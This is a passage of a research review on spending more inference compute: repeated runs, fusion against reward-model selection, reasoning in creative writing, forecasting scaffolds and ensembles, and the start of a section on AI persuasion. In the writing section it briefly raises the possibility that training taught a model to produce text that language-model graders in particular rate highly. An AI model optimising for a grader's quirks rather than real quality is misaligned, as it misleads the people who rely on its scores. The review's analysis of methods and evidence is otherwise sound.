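Resubmitting lets a model build on its earlier answers, but it can keep the model close to its first idea. McFadyen and colleagues therefore compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, using the same pass mark of 0.38 for HealthBench.

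Scores on all five benchmarks rose when the model started afresh. HealthBench, the most open-ended, gained the most, from 50.1% to 78.4%. Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%, TerminalBench gained 6.3 points, and FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained 2.8 points each. By contrast, HealthBench scores had barely changed when a single run received more tokens.

Part of the HealthBench gain is an artefact of the grader's noise, which gives each extra run another chance of a lucky mark. Ten runs also used more computation than one, because a single run usually stopped long before it used its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

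Even if much of the HealthBench gain is noise, the pool of ten answers probably contained some clearly better than a typical one. To benefit from them, a user needs a way to turn the pool into one good answer.

### Selecting against fusing

*Thomson*, a technical report from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, deals with that step. It describes the company's own model, built by further training the open model Qwen3.5-397B. The team compared several search methods on open-ended tasks, giving each the same number of tokens. Besides best-of-N, revision and fusion, they tried beam search, which extends only the highest-scoring partial answers, and particle filtering, which keeps a population of partial answers and copies the promising ones.

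The best candidate in the pool improved steadily as the team used more compute for sampling, but turning the pool into a final answer was difficult. The reward models' rankings correlated only weakly with true quality, so choosing by reward model was close to choosing at random at any compute budget. Selection by reward model recovered about 15% of the headroom, which is the gap between the average single answer and the best candidate, while fusion recovered roughly 40%. If a single answer averaged 70 points and the best candidate averaged 80, selection would reach 71.5 and fusion 74. In the best-of-N formula, recovering 15% corresponds to a ρ of 0.15.

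Searches guided by process reward models, which score partial answers, made results worse because the candidates became too similar. These searches drop low-scoring partial answers early, so the remaining candidates share most of their text.

The fusion method builds on *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*, in which Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues argue that picking one candidate throws away useful information in the others. In the Thomson version, the model writes three candidates and then fuses them in one further call, which the team counts as N = 4. The markers that set off each candidate's reasoning in the prompt often confused the model, so the team replaced them with plain labels. The model also tended to copy the candidates' layout until the team added an instruction to follow only the format that the task required.

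On eight benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, fusion scored between 1.4 and 8.8 points higher than a single answer. The three largest gains were on tax questions (from 44.0 to 52.8), legal research (from 73.4 to 78.6) and a finance benchmark (from 39.0 to 42.1). An outside evaluator, Vals AI, scored those three, not the company's own graders. The other five gains were below 2.5 points. If fusion also recovered 40% of the headroom on these benchmarks, between about 2 and 13 points of possible improvement remained.

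The results do not apply directly to domains without a verifier, because some of these benchmarks, including multiple-choice law exams, have answer keys, and none covers creative writing, forecasting, persuasion or strategic planning. Generating the single answer also took about a quarter of the computation, so these gains don't show how fusion compares with other ways of using the same amount. The matched comparison with reward-model selection is better evidence for fusion.

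When the Thomson team increased the pool from N = 4 to N = 8 on five groups of benchmarks, the score stayed level or fell on four of them. If N = 8 means seven candidates and one fusion call, the bell-curve model implies that the best candidate should have improved from 0.85 to 1.35 standard deviations above average. The team concludes that the extra candidates did not contribute to the final answer. Alternatively, seven long candidates may be harder to read and combine in one call, in which case fusing them in smaller groups might work better.

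### Smaller gains for better models

The Thomson team also applied the same fusion method to the original Qwen model. Averaged over four groups of benchmarks, fusion added 6.1 points to Qwen's score and 2.0 to Thomson's. With a single answer, Thomson scored 71.9, slightly more than the 71.2 that Qwen reached with fusion, which used about four times the compute. The company has an interest in this result because it argues for further training in its report, but the team ran the same fusion setup on both models.

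McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern. On all five of their main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from ten separate runs than older ones did. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 even did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. The trend is tentative because it is based on only six models and twelve FrontierMath problems.

On FrontierMath, however, the later models generally kept improving as a single run grew longer, while the two oldest stopped improving at smaller budgets. An evaluator who tested only repeated short runs could conclude that search was becoming less useful for newer models, even though longer runs let them solve problems that earlier models could not.

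## Do longer reasoning and reranking improve creative writing?

Longer reasoning has doubled or tripled some models' scores on a maths competition but raised their scores on writing benchmarks by less than one point out of 100. Choosing among edited versions of a draft has worked much better. When a reward model trained on expert edits picked the best of twenty versions, professional writers preferred its choice to a random version about two times in three. So models' default reasoning seems to improve their writing very little, but other kinds of search may still help.

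### Thinking switched on and off

Many recent models have a mode for longer reasoning, which developers call thinking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, compared models with and without it on two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench, and on two sets of competition maths problems. Each cell gives the score without thinking, then with it:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek |
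|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 → 79.1 | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 79.8 → 80.4 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
| MATH-500 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The maths figures are percentages of problems solved and the writing figures are average marks, so a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on the other. It is better to compare the gain from thinking with the gaps between models on the writing benchmark. Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of Qwen3-8B, scored 67.4 on WritingBench, and GPT-5 scored 85.9. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by about a seventh of its lead over Qwen3-4B.

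Only the Qwen3-8B comparison holds the model fixed, because the researchers turned its thinking on and off through its instructions. The other two columns each compare a pair of separately trained models, so they mix the effects of thinking and training. But the writing gains are about the same size in all three columns. All six gains are positive, which suggests a small real improvement. However, the six results aren't independent, because the same models appear on both benchmarks.

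Both benchmarks mix fiction with other kinds of writing. WritingBench has over 1,200 tasks across creative, persuasive, informative, technical, business and legal writing, and HelloBench includes summaries and answers to open-ended questions. The average scores therefore can't show whether thinking helped stories more than business plans. Language models also graded both benchmarks, and they may miss improvements that a human reader would notice.

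### What models do while they think about writing

To find out why thinking helped so little, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the steps in the models' reasoning into five kinds: setting subgoals, checking an answer, backtracking after an error, working backwards from a goal, and summarising progress. On maths, checking and backtracking did a lot to help the models reach correct answers. On writing, the models mostly set subgoals and rarely checked or backtracked. For the library-book story, a model would choose an opening, a conversation at the desk and an ending, then write the story without checking whether the ending works.

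A model might well behave this way because it cannot recognise a bad ending, but the pattern could also come from training. Reasoning models learn to check their work largely on problems where a verifier rewards correct answers, and they may not do the same when writing. Liu and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation, arguing that only part of writing is a matter of taste and that a language model can detect repetition, factual errors, and parts of the request that the writer ignored. If so, training a model to look for such faults should raise its scores.

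The training examples came from exchanges between a writer model and a judge model. The judge scored the writer's draft against a list of criteria and commented on it. The writer then restated those comments as if they were its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revised the draft. The pipeline kept a revision only if the judge's score rose, and it allowed at most three rounds.

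In one example, the model revises its plan for a shopping centre's anniversary week. A light show from 12:00 to 20:00 overlaps with a celebrity appearance from 14:00 to 16:00 in the same plaza, so the model moves the start of the light show to 18:00. This kind of scheduling error is almost as easy for a reader to check as a mistake in arithmetic.

Qwen3-8B learned from 3,000 of these examples and then went through reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3.1 comparing its answers to good reference answers. In one version, it also earned a reward for useful reflections, meaning those that found a real problem, proposed a sensible fix and led to a change in the final text. These are the WritingBench scores for the main versions:

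| Training given to Qwen3-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Revised answers only, without the reasoning | 76.7 |
| Imitating a larger thinking model | 78.8 |
| Revised answers with reflections | 80.7 |
| Imitating a larger thinking model, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Reflections, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| Reflections, then reinforcement learning with a reward for useful ones | 83.8 |

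The full method gained 12.0 points, but most of that gain probably had little to do with reflection. Imitating a larger thinking model and then applying reinforcement learning gained 8.4 points on its own. That leaves 3.6 points for the emphasis on reflection, and 1.6 of those came from the extra reward.

Even the 3.6 points may include other effects. The judge's comments came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably a stronger model than the Qwen model that the control version imitated. A model trained on the revised answers alone scored 4.0 points lower than one trained on the answers with reflections, but that control removed all the reasoning, including the planning.

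These gains come from training the model, not from inference compute. Rewarding useful reflections shortened the model's reasoning by about 20% while the score rose from 82.2 to 83.8, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. Running the trained model with thinking switched off would show how much of its score depends on reasoning at inference time, but the main results don't include that comparison.

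Training raised the grader's scores by 12 points, so the grader can detect differences in this range, and insensitivity is unlikely to be the whole reason that thinking added only 0.6 in the first table. However, the judge and the grader may favor the same qualities in writing, and training may have taught the model to produce text that language models in particular rate highly.

Liu and colleagues also had a language model classify the revisions that had improved the text, though the boundaries between its categories are loose. On WritingBench, about 70% of these revisions made the writing clearer, deeper, more coherent or more complete, 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% brought the text back into line with the request. On a benchmark of research reports, where the model worked from supplied documents, correcting errors and fixing missed requirements made up 59%. So in general writing,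 most of the useful revisions improved the quality of the prose or content rather than fixing errors like the light-show clash, and judging them was closer to a matter of taste.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic et al., 2026) describes a model trained to plan at greater length. The training text consists of about 6,000 public-domain books, each preceded by a plan that runs from the premise down to individual scenes, and the plans make up 39% of it. The paper reports that the model writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers were evaluating their own company's product, and any improvement would again come from training.

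### Reading stories and filling gaps

A model can only revise a story well if it can identify how the story works, such as which events drive the plot and which only add detail. *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on chapters from English literary fiction. Each model received a chapter with the events marked and had to classify each event as advancing, elaborating on or suspending the plot, and identify which other event it depends on. The overall score, between 0 and 1, combines accuracy on the two tasks.

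Of the ten models tested both with and without thinking, five scored higher with it and five scored lower, and the average change was about +0.01. GPT-5.1 improved the most, from 0.08 to 0.36, while Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 0.37 to 0.20. GPT-5.1's gain came entirely from linking events to each other, where its score rose from 0.05 to 0.68. Its score for labelling events fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Lu and colleagues suggest that thinking pushes models towards narrow causal reasoning, which can help with local structure but hurt their grasp of the whole.

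The test set has only about ten chapters, and the answer key records only one interpretation of each. Two annotators who labelled the events independently had a consistency score of only 0.49, and other annotators settled their disagreements. The experiment also tested reading, so it can't show that thinking fails to improve writing, but it suggests one reason a model may gain little from criticising its own drafts.

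In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) tested open models on a task closer to writing. They removed one to three sentences from short stories, news articles and Wikipedia entries, and asked the models to fill the gap. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and consistency with the rest of the passage.

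Telling the ten largest models to reason step by step raised their average score from 3.80 to 3.82. Telling them to consider alternative events lowered it to 3.65. The researchers think this was probably because the instruction drew the models away from the text they had been given.

Reasoning prompts seemed to help with short stories more than with factual text. When the model filled gaps in the middle of five-sentence stories from one collection, 67.0% of its fillings earned an average score above 4 with ordinary prompts, and 72.6% did with reasoning prompts. For news and Wikipedia, the share fell. But some of the ordinary prompts contained no instructions, while every reasoning prompt included a moderately detailed explanation of the task, so clearer instructions may account for part of the difference.

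The study is a weak test of longer reasoning because it limited each output to twice the length of the missing passage. If that limit also applied to the reasoning prompts, a model filling a one-sentence gap had room for about one sentence of reasoning.

### An early tree search

Unlike these experiments, *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) had GPT-4 write several candidates and choose between them using a tree search. The researchers gave the model four unrelated sentences and asked it to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of those sentences.

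Over 100 tasks, GPT-4 gave passages written with the tree search an average of 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for passages written after a single brief plan and 6.19 for passages written with no plan. The tree search used far more computation than either alternative, as the overview *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) also notes.

GPT-4 judged both the candidates during the search and the finished passages, so its scores may overstate the improvement. The task is also somewhat like a puzzle. A writer who must get from one arbitrary sentence to another needs a plan more than someone writing an ordinary story does, and can more easily tell when the plan has failed. And GPT-4 in 2023 did not reason before answering unless prompted to, so a plan may have helped it more than it would help a recent model.

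### Choosing among twenty edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested reward-model selection with human judges. The judges also saw a version the model had not picked, which makes it possible to measure what selection adds.

The researchers started with 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, each paired with a version that a trained writer had edited. They used 1,000 of these pairs to train a reward model that scores paragraphs from 1 to 10. They also used the edits to train GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as editors, which list the weak phrases in a draft, such as clichés, and then replace each one.

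GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts between them, covering literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing. The editors produced twenty edited versions of each draft, and the researchers threw out any version that the reward model scored below the draft. For each draft, three of nine professional writers then ranked the draft itself, a random edit from those that remained, and the edit with the highest score, which gave 300 rankings.

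The selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the original draft 2.26. The random edit gained 0.17 of a place over the draft, and the selected edit gained a further 0.51. Selection accounts for at least three quarters of the improvement, since even the random edit had already passed a first round of selection. The selected edit ranked best in all three kinds of writing and for both models, most clearly in fiction and for GPT-4o.

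The selected edit's average rank of 1.58 among three texts means that it won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two. Those two had similar average ranks, so the selected edit probably beat the random edit about two times in three and the draft a little more often. These separate rates are estimates, because the average ranks don't determine them exactly.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report a preference rate of 66%, rising to 72.2% where the reward model's scores differed by more than a point. In the abstract, they present this as a preference for the selected writing. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as how often the writers agreed with the reward model, which appears to include comparisons between random edits and drafts. The rate therefore doesn't directly measure how much selection improves the writing, though it is close to the estimate from the ranks.

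The reward model's scores matched writers' preferences more often when they were far apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. In one example from the paper, a passage about a novelist and his father, the draft scored 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the selected edit 6.84. The selected edit is much shorter than the draft and drops most of its stock phrases, including one about faith "echoing in my thoughts whenever doubt crept in".

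When a scorer's pick from twenty candidates beats a random candidate two times in three, the best-of-N formula gives a ρ of about 0.3. Quality here means one writer's opinion, and writers disagree, so even an excellent scorer would have a ρ well below 1. The 0.3 is higher than the 0.15 for the reward models in the Thomson experiments and the 0.2 for GPT-5 as a judge of chatbot answers, though each study measured quality differently.

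This result rules out the broad claim that search cannot do much for creative writing. The gain seems to have come from a better scorer. The reward model had learned from a thousand examples of trained writers' edits, and language models without this training were poor judges of writing quality in the same paper. A model that reasons about a story must rely on its own judgement. The narrower claim that default reasoning adds little still holds for the models that Liu and colleagues tested. However, that evidence comes from scores given by language models, on benchmarks that mix fiction with other writing, and human readers might judge the same texts differently.

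The writers ranked the selected edits above the alternatives, but a ranking doesn't measure how good the edits were. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a second version of the reward model on additional human writing and used it to score passages by award-winning authors and by language models. The award-winning authors' median was 8.9. Language models given short prompts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. When the prompts supplied most of the content, the newest models reached about 7.0, and students on writing courses reached 8.6 from the same material. Paragraphs by five of the award-winning authors had scores of 10 in the training data, so the reward model's scores were bound to be biased towards those authors to some extent. Still, the researchers say their edited texts are nowhere near expert quality.

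The experiment also used only short passages, models from 2024 and a single pool size. A scorer that can spot a cliché in a paragraph may be much less useful for choosing between whole novels. The formula predicts that choosing from a hundred edits instead of twenty would increase the gain from selection by about a third, provided the larger pool didn't mainly turn up edits that the reward model overrates.

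## Do more samples and more scaffolding improve forecasts?

Averaging several forecasts from one model improves accuracy, but ten runs give about 90% of the gain that unlimited runs could. Scaffolds that look up news, correct a model's excess caution or mix different models can improve accuracy further. By September 2026, systems built this way had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

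### An exact score that arrives too late

The usual measure of a forecast is its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by answering 70% rather than exaggerating.

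A forecast can be scored exactly, but only once the outcome is known, which is too late to choose among candidate forecasts. Developers can still use scores on old questions to build a better scaffold. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasting start-ups give their systems snapshots of past data and see how different instructions or sources would have changed the predictions.

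Testing on questions that have already been resolved can also produce false gains, because later information leaks in. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search provider about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024, and it returned a price from July 2025. One model, gpt-oss-120b, appeared to forecast better than market prices, but leaks had affected 57% of the questions.

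### What averaging removes

Runs of the same model on the same question give different forecasts, partly because the model picks its words at random and partly because it may read different articles. Suppose its forecasts for one question average m, with a variance of s², and the outcome is y. If K runs are independent, the expected squared error of their average is

(m − y)² + s²/K

Over a whole set of questions, this becomes

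expected score = B + v/K

where B is the score of the model's mean forecasts and v is the average variance between runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

For example, if half the runs give 60%, half give 80%, and the event happens, a single run scores 0.16 or 0.04, for an average of 0.10. The average of a great many runs is 70%, which scores 0.09. The 0.01 difference is the variance among runs. Further runs will not move the forecast from 70% towards 100%.

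*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed to estimate this limit for GPT-5.1, a recent model. The model had access to web search and answered 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. One run scored 0.1517, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Putting K = 1 and K = 10 into the formula gives v as about 0.011 and B as about 0.1406.

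Those last two figures are estimates from the published scores and do not appear in the paper. They assume independent runs, and both published scores carry some sampling error. A v of 0.011 means that a typical run's forecast differs by about ten percentage points from the model's average forecast on the same question.

On these estimates, five runs would score 0.1428 and a hundred would score 0.1407. Going beyond ten runs could improve the score by only about 0.001. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern on different questions, where scores improved sharply from one run to five but only modestly from five to fifteen.

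### Consistency as an early check

Some forecasting mistakes can be detected before the outcome is known. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, the forecasts are inconsistent and at least one must be wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which consistency correlated with accuracy, so consistency might be used to score forecasts before the questions resolve.

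Making forecasts consistent does little on its own to improve them. When Yuan and colleagues changed the forecasts by the smallest amount that would make them consistent, the score improved only from 0.1517 to 0.1474. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts without seeing the reasoning behind them, it satisfied every constraint, but the score worsened to 0.1577. In the election example, consistency doesn't show whether the 40% is too low or the 50% too high.

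Their own method therefore also uses the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 writes several questions related to the original, which may cover the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, or a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecasts all of them, about seven per group including the original. A smaller Qwen model, which the researchers trained on earlier questions with known outcomes, then reads the forecasts and the reasoning and revises each probability.

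| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1517 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 |
| Unlimited runs (estimate) | 0.1406 |
| Full consistency method | 0.1375 |
| Same, trained without a penalty for inconsistency | 0.1370 |
| Same, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | 0.1382 |
| Same, without the reasoning | 0.1476 |
| Same, with untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | 0.1428 |

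The full method cut inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. It scored 0.0042 better than averaging ten runs, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). If the difference is real, the method improved forecasts more than averaging alone can.

The gain in accuracy does not seem to come from consistency. The score stayed about the same without the penalty for inconsistency or without the related questions. Most of the drop came from removing the reasoning. The trained model apparently used information in the written arguments that is lost when a system averages only the numbers, such as signs that a run relied on an outdated poll. Given the same material but without this training, GPT-5.1 did no better than a plain average of ten runs, so the extra gain seems to depend on training with known outcomes as well as on inference compute.

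### Which parts of a scaffold help

The AIA Forecaster is a scaffold from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, research a question independently and decide what to look up. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements, and runs more news searches to settle them. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the original ten. A final step recalibrates the result by pushing it away from 50%.

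Alur and colleagues tested these parts on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The human comparison group is superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No news retrieval | 0.1230 |
| One run with retrieval | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with retrieval | 0.1140 |
| A model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
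| A supervisor that can look things up | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, recalibrated | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |

Retrieval improved the score most, lowering it from 0.1230 to 0.1140. In a small test on 64 live prediction markets, the system scored 0.1002 with retrieval. Without it, the score was 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Letting the model choose its own follow-up searches also worked better than giving it the results of three fixed queries.

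The choice of search provider may matter less. Alur and colleagues found a gap between two providers, but *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people and AI systems compete, reports that eleven bots using the same model with different search setups scored the same within noise.

Averaging the ten forecasts improved the score by 0.0042. By the same formula, averaging unlimited runs would give a score of about 0.1135. When a model was asked to pick the best of the ten forecasts, the score was 0.1191, no better than a single run, as expected from a weak scorer. When it read all ten and wrote its own forecast, the result was worse than averaging because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did slightly better than the limit for averaging, probably because it could bring in new facts.

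Recalibration improved the score by 0.0064 and needs almost no computation. It multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by √3, so 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. This helps if a model is too cautious, as Alur and colleagues found theirs was. They report the same score, 0.1076, for the recalibrated average and for the full system with its supervisor, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything after recalibration.

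In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the same correction made GPT-5.1's forecasts slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. GPT-5.1 may be less cautious than o3. Yuan and colleagues also seem to have applied the correction to single runs, which tend to be more extreme than averages and so require less correction.

Developers' experience suggests the scaffold as a whole makes a difference. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* combined answers from 39 developers with their tournament results and concluded that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses a frontier model. But 29 of the 39 had won prizes, and good developers may differ from others in ways a survey doesn't capture.

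### Prompts and longer reasoning

Changing the prompt alone improves forecasts very little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions from ForecastBench. The prompts included asking the model to reason step by step, asking it to imagine that the forecast had failed, and offering it a tip.

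In the main analysis, no prompt gave a statistically clear improvement. The best one, which had the model estimate how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases, lowered the Brier score by an estimated 0.014. In a simpler analysis, that prompt and two others gave small gains. One of those two had the model start from the historical frequency of similar events. Two prompts made forecasts clearly worse. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030, and one called Propose-Evaluate-Select raised it by 0.033.

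A second study tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of the prompts combined the best ideas from the first study, while others came from earlier research or automatic prompt generators. Again, none clearly helped. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters made the model work through conditional odds and raised the score by 0.023.

The models in these experiments had no news to read, and some questions were close to coin tosses. One was whether the daily average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. A better prompt can't improve forecasts much on a question like that, so the results may understate what prompting could add to a system with good information.

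*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gave models news summaries, asked for five forecasts per question, and scored the median. o3 scored 0.1352 (lower is better), while o3-pro, which OpenAI designed to think for longer, scored 0.1386. Each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain from the extra thinking. o3 did much worse, scoring 0.1985, when asked to write a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters.

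### Mixing different models

Repeated runs of one model share its systematic errors, so averaging them leaves those errors in place. Another model may make different errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an old identity to explain why averaging across different models helps. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus their variance around that average.

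If one model's mean forecast is 60%, another's is 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Running either model more times would not produce this gain. But the second model alone would have done better than the combination, so combining models works best when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

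Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting start-up Mantic tested five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Their score gives 0 points for answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were very similar. Shifting weight to a model that Mantic trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points.

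When limited to five forecasts per question, the best ensemble combined two from Mantic's model with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but replacing it made the ensemble 1.7 points worse, a larger drop than from replacing any other model. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The researchers chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same questions they used to grade it, which favours lucky combinations, and reported no confidence intervals. They also capped each model at three forecasts, so the comparison didn't include a team of five runs from the strongest model. The identity guarantees that disagreement between equally good models helps, but measuring how much it helps would require a larger set of questions.

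### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

The AIA Forecaster's score of 0.1076 was slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110, but the difference was not statistically clear. It stayed ahead when Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the human forecasts. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, however, it scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106.

Other comparisons still favoured people well into 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were ahead and projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the professionals won again. In May, Ben Wilson of Metaculus wrote in *AI Forecasting in 2026* that the professional team had beaten the bot team in every comparison so far.

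The results changed over the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

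The Cup is a less strict test than a direct match between a bot team and professionals. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition games. The rankings also depend on how many questions an entrant answers, and a bot can easily answer all of them, while most people don't. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, but it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions.

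The top forecasting systems add a lot of scaffolding to the underlying models. Some combine models from several companies and have them debate, and Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind these specialised systems. If so, the best scaffolds improve forecasts about as much as six months of progress in the models does.

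The same article warns that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Such questions are also harder to score, because if the condition never comes true, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

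### Irreducible uncertainty and poor method

A high Brier score can come from a bad forecaster or from an unpredictable event. Let q be the event's true chance, given everything that anyone could have known at the time. The expected score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is irreducible. If the true chance of an event is 70%, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.21. The second term is the forecaster's error, which a better method can reduce.

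The estimated averaging limit of 0.1406 for GPT-5.1 includes both irreducible error and the model's own error, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. If every question had a true chance of either 15% or 85%, the irreducible error would be 0.1275 and the model's error would be small. If the true chances were all 5% or 95%, the irreducible error would be only 0.0475, and most of the score would come from poor forecasting.

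Comparing methods on the same questions gives a lower bound on avoidable error. On the prediction-market questions, a mixture of the AIA Forecaster and the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. So about 0.02 of the AIA Forecaster's 0.1258 was avoidable, mostly by using information that traders already had. Equal scores for people and AI are not evidence that either has reached the irreducible minimum, since both may lack the same information.

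Irreducible uncertainty also changes with the news. Alur and colleagues describe a prediction market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would be released before the end of 2025. After Elon Musk announced in late June that it would be released in early July, the market's odds jumped to between 95% and 99%. Extra sampling could not have supplied that information before the announcement, though someone inside the company might have had it.

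### Horizons of years

Forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore make forecasts useful several times further ahead, but these figures cover less than a year and can't be extrapolated to ten or twenty years.

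The AI results above cover even shorter periods. Lu's questions resolved after 38 days on average, and those in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines as late as 2050, but nobody can score a question until it resolves. None of these experiments varied the number of runs or the amount of reasoning on questions that took years to resolve.

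Current models have no ten-year forecasting record, because they haven't existed for ten years. Testing them on questions from 2015 doesn't solve this, because their training data includes what happened next. Someone could train a model only on older text, but that would leave much less training data. People's old forecasts are easier to use, because a prediction an expert wrote down in 2005 can't have been influenced by later events.

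Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used three subagents and answered 7% after five minutes. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that it is hard to persuade people to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

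The averaging formula holds at any horizon, so more runs would make the 7% estimate more stable, but they would not correct a mistake that all the runs share, such as underestimating how fast medicine will advance. Retrieval probably helps less, because today's news has less bearing on 2040 than on next month. Recalibration could make the forecast worse if it exaggerates the model's confidence about a distant event. The √3 correction would turn 7% into about 1%, and nobody can check whether that is more accurate until 2040.

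## Does selecting among replies make AI more persuasive?

In experiments with real people, choosing each reply from a dozen or more candidates made open models clearly more persuasive, but it added less than one percentage point on average for the leading models of early 2025. Even without this selection, AI already persuades better than expert humans in text conversations.

### What one reading costs

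Researchers usually measure persuasion as a change in attitude. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, hold a conversation or read a message, and then rate the statement again. Ratings can also change for other reasons, such as having more time to think, so a control group does the same without any attempt at persuasion. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, usually adjusted for their initial ratings. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Other studies measure behaviour, such as how much of a cash bonus people give to charity.

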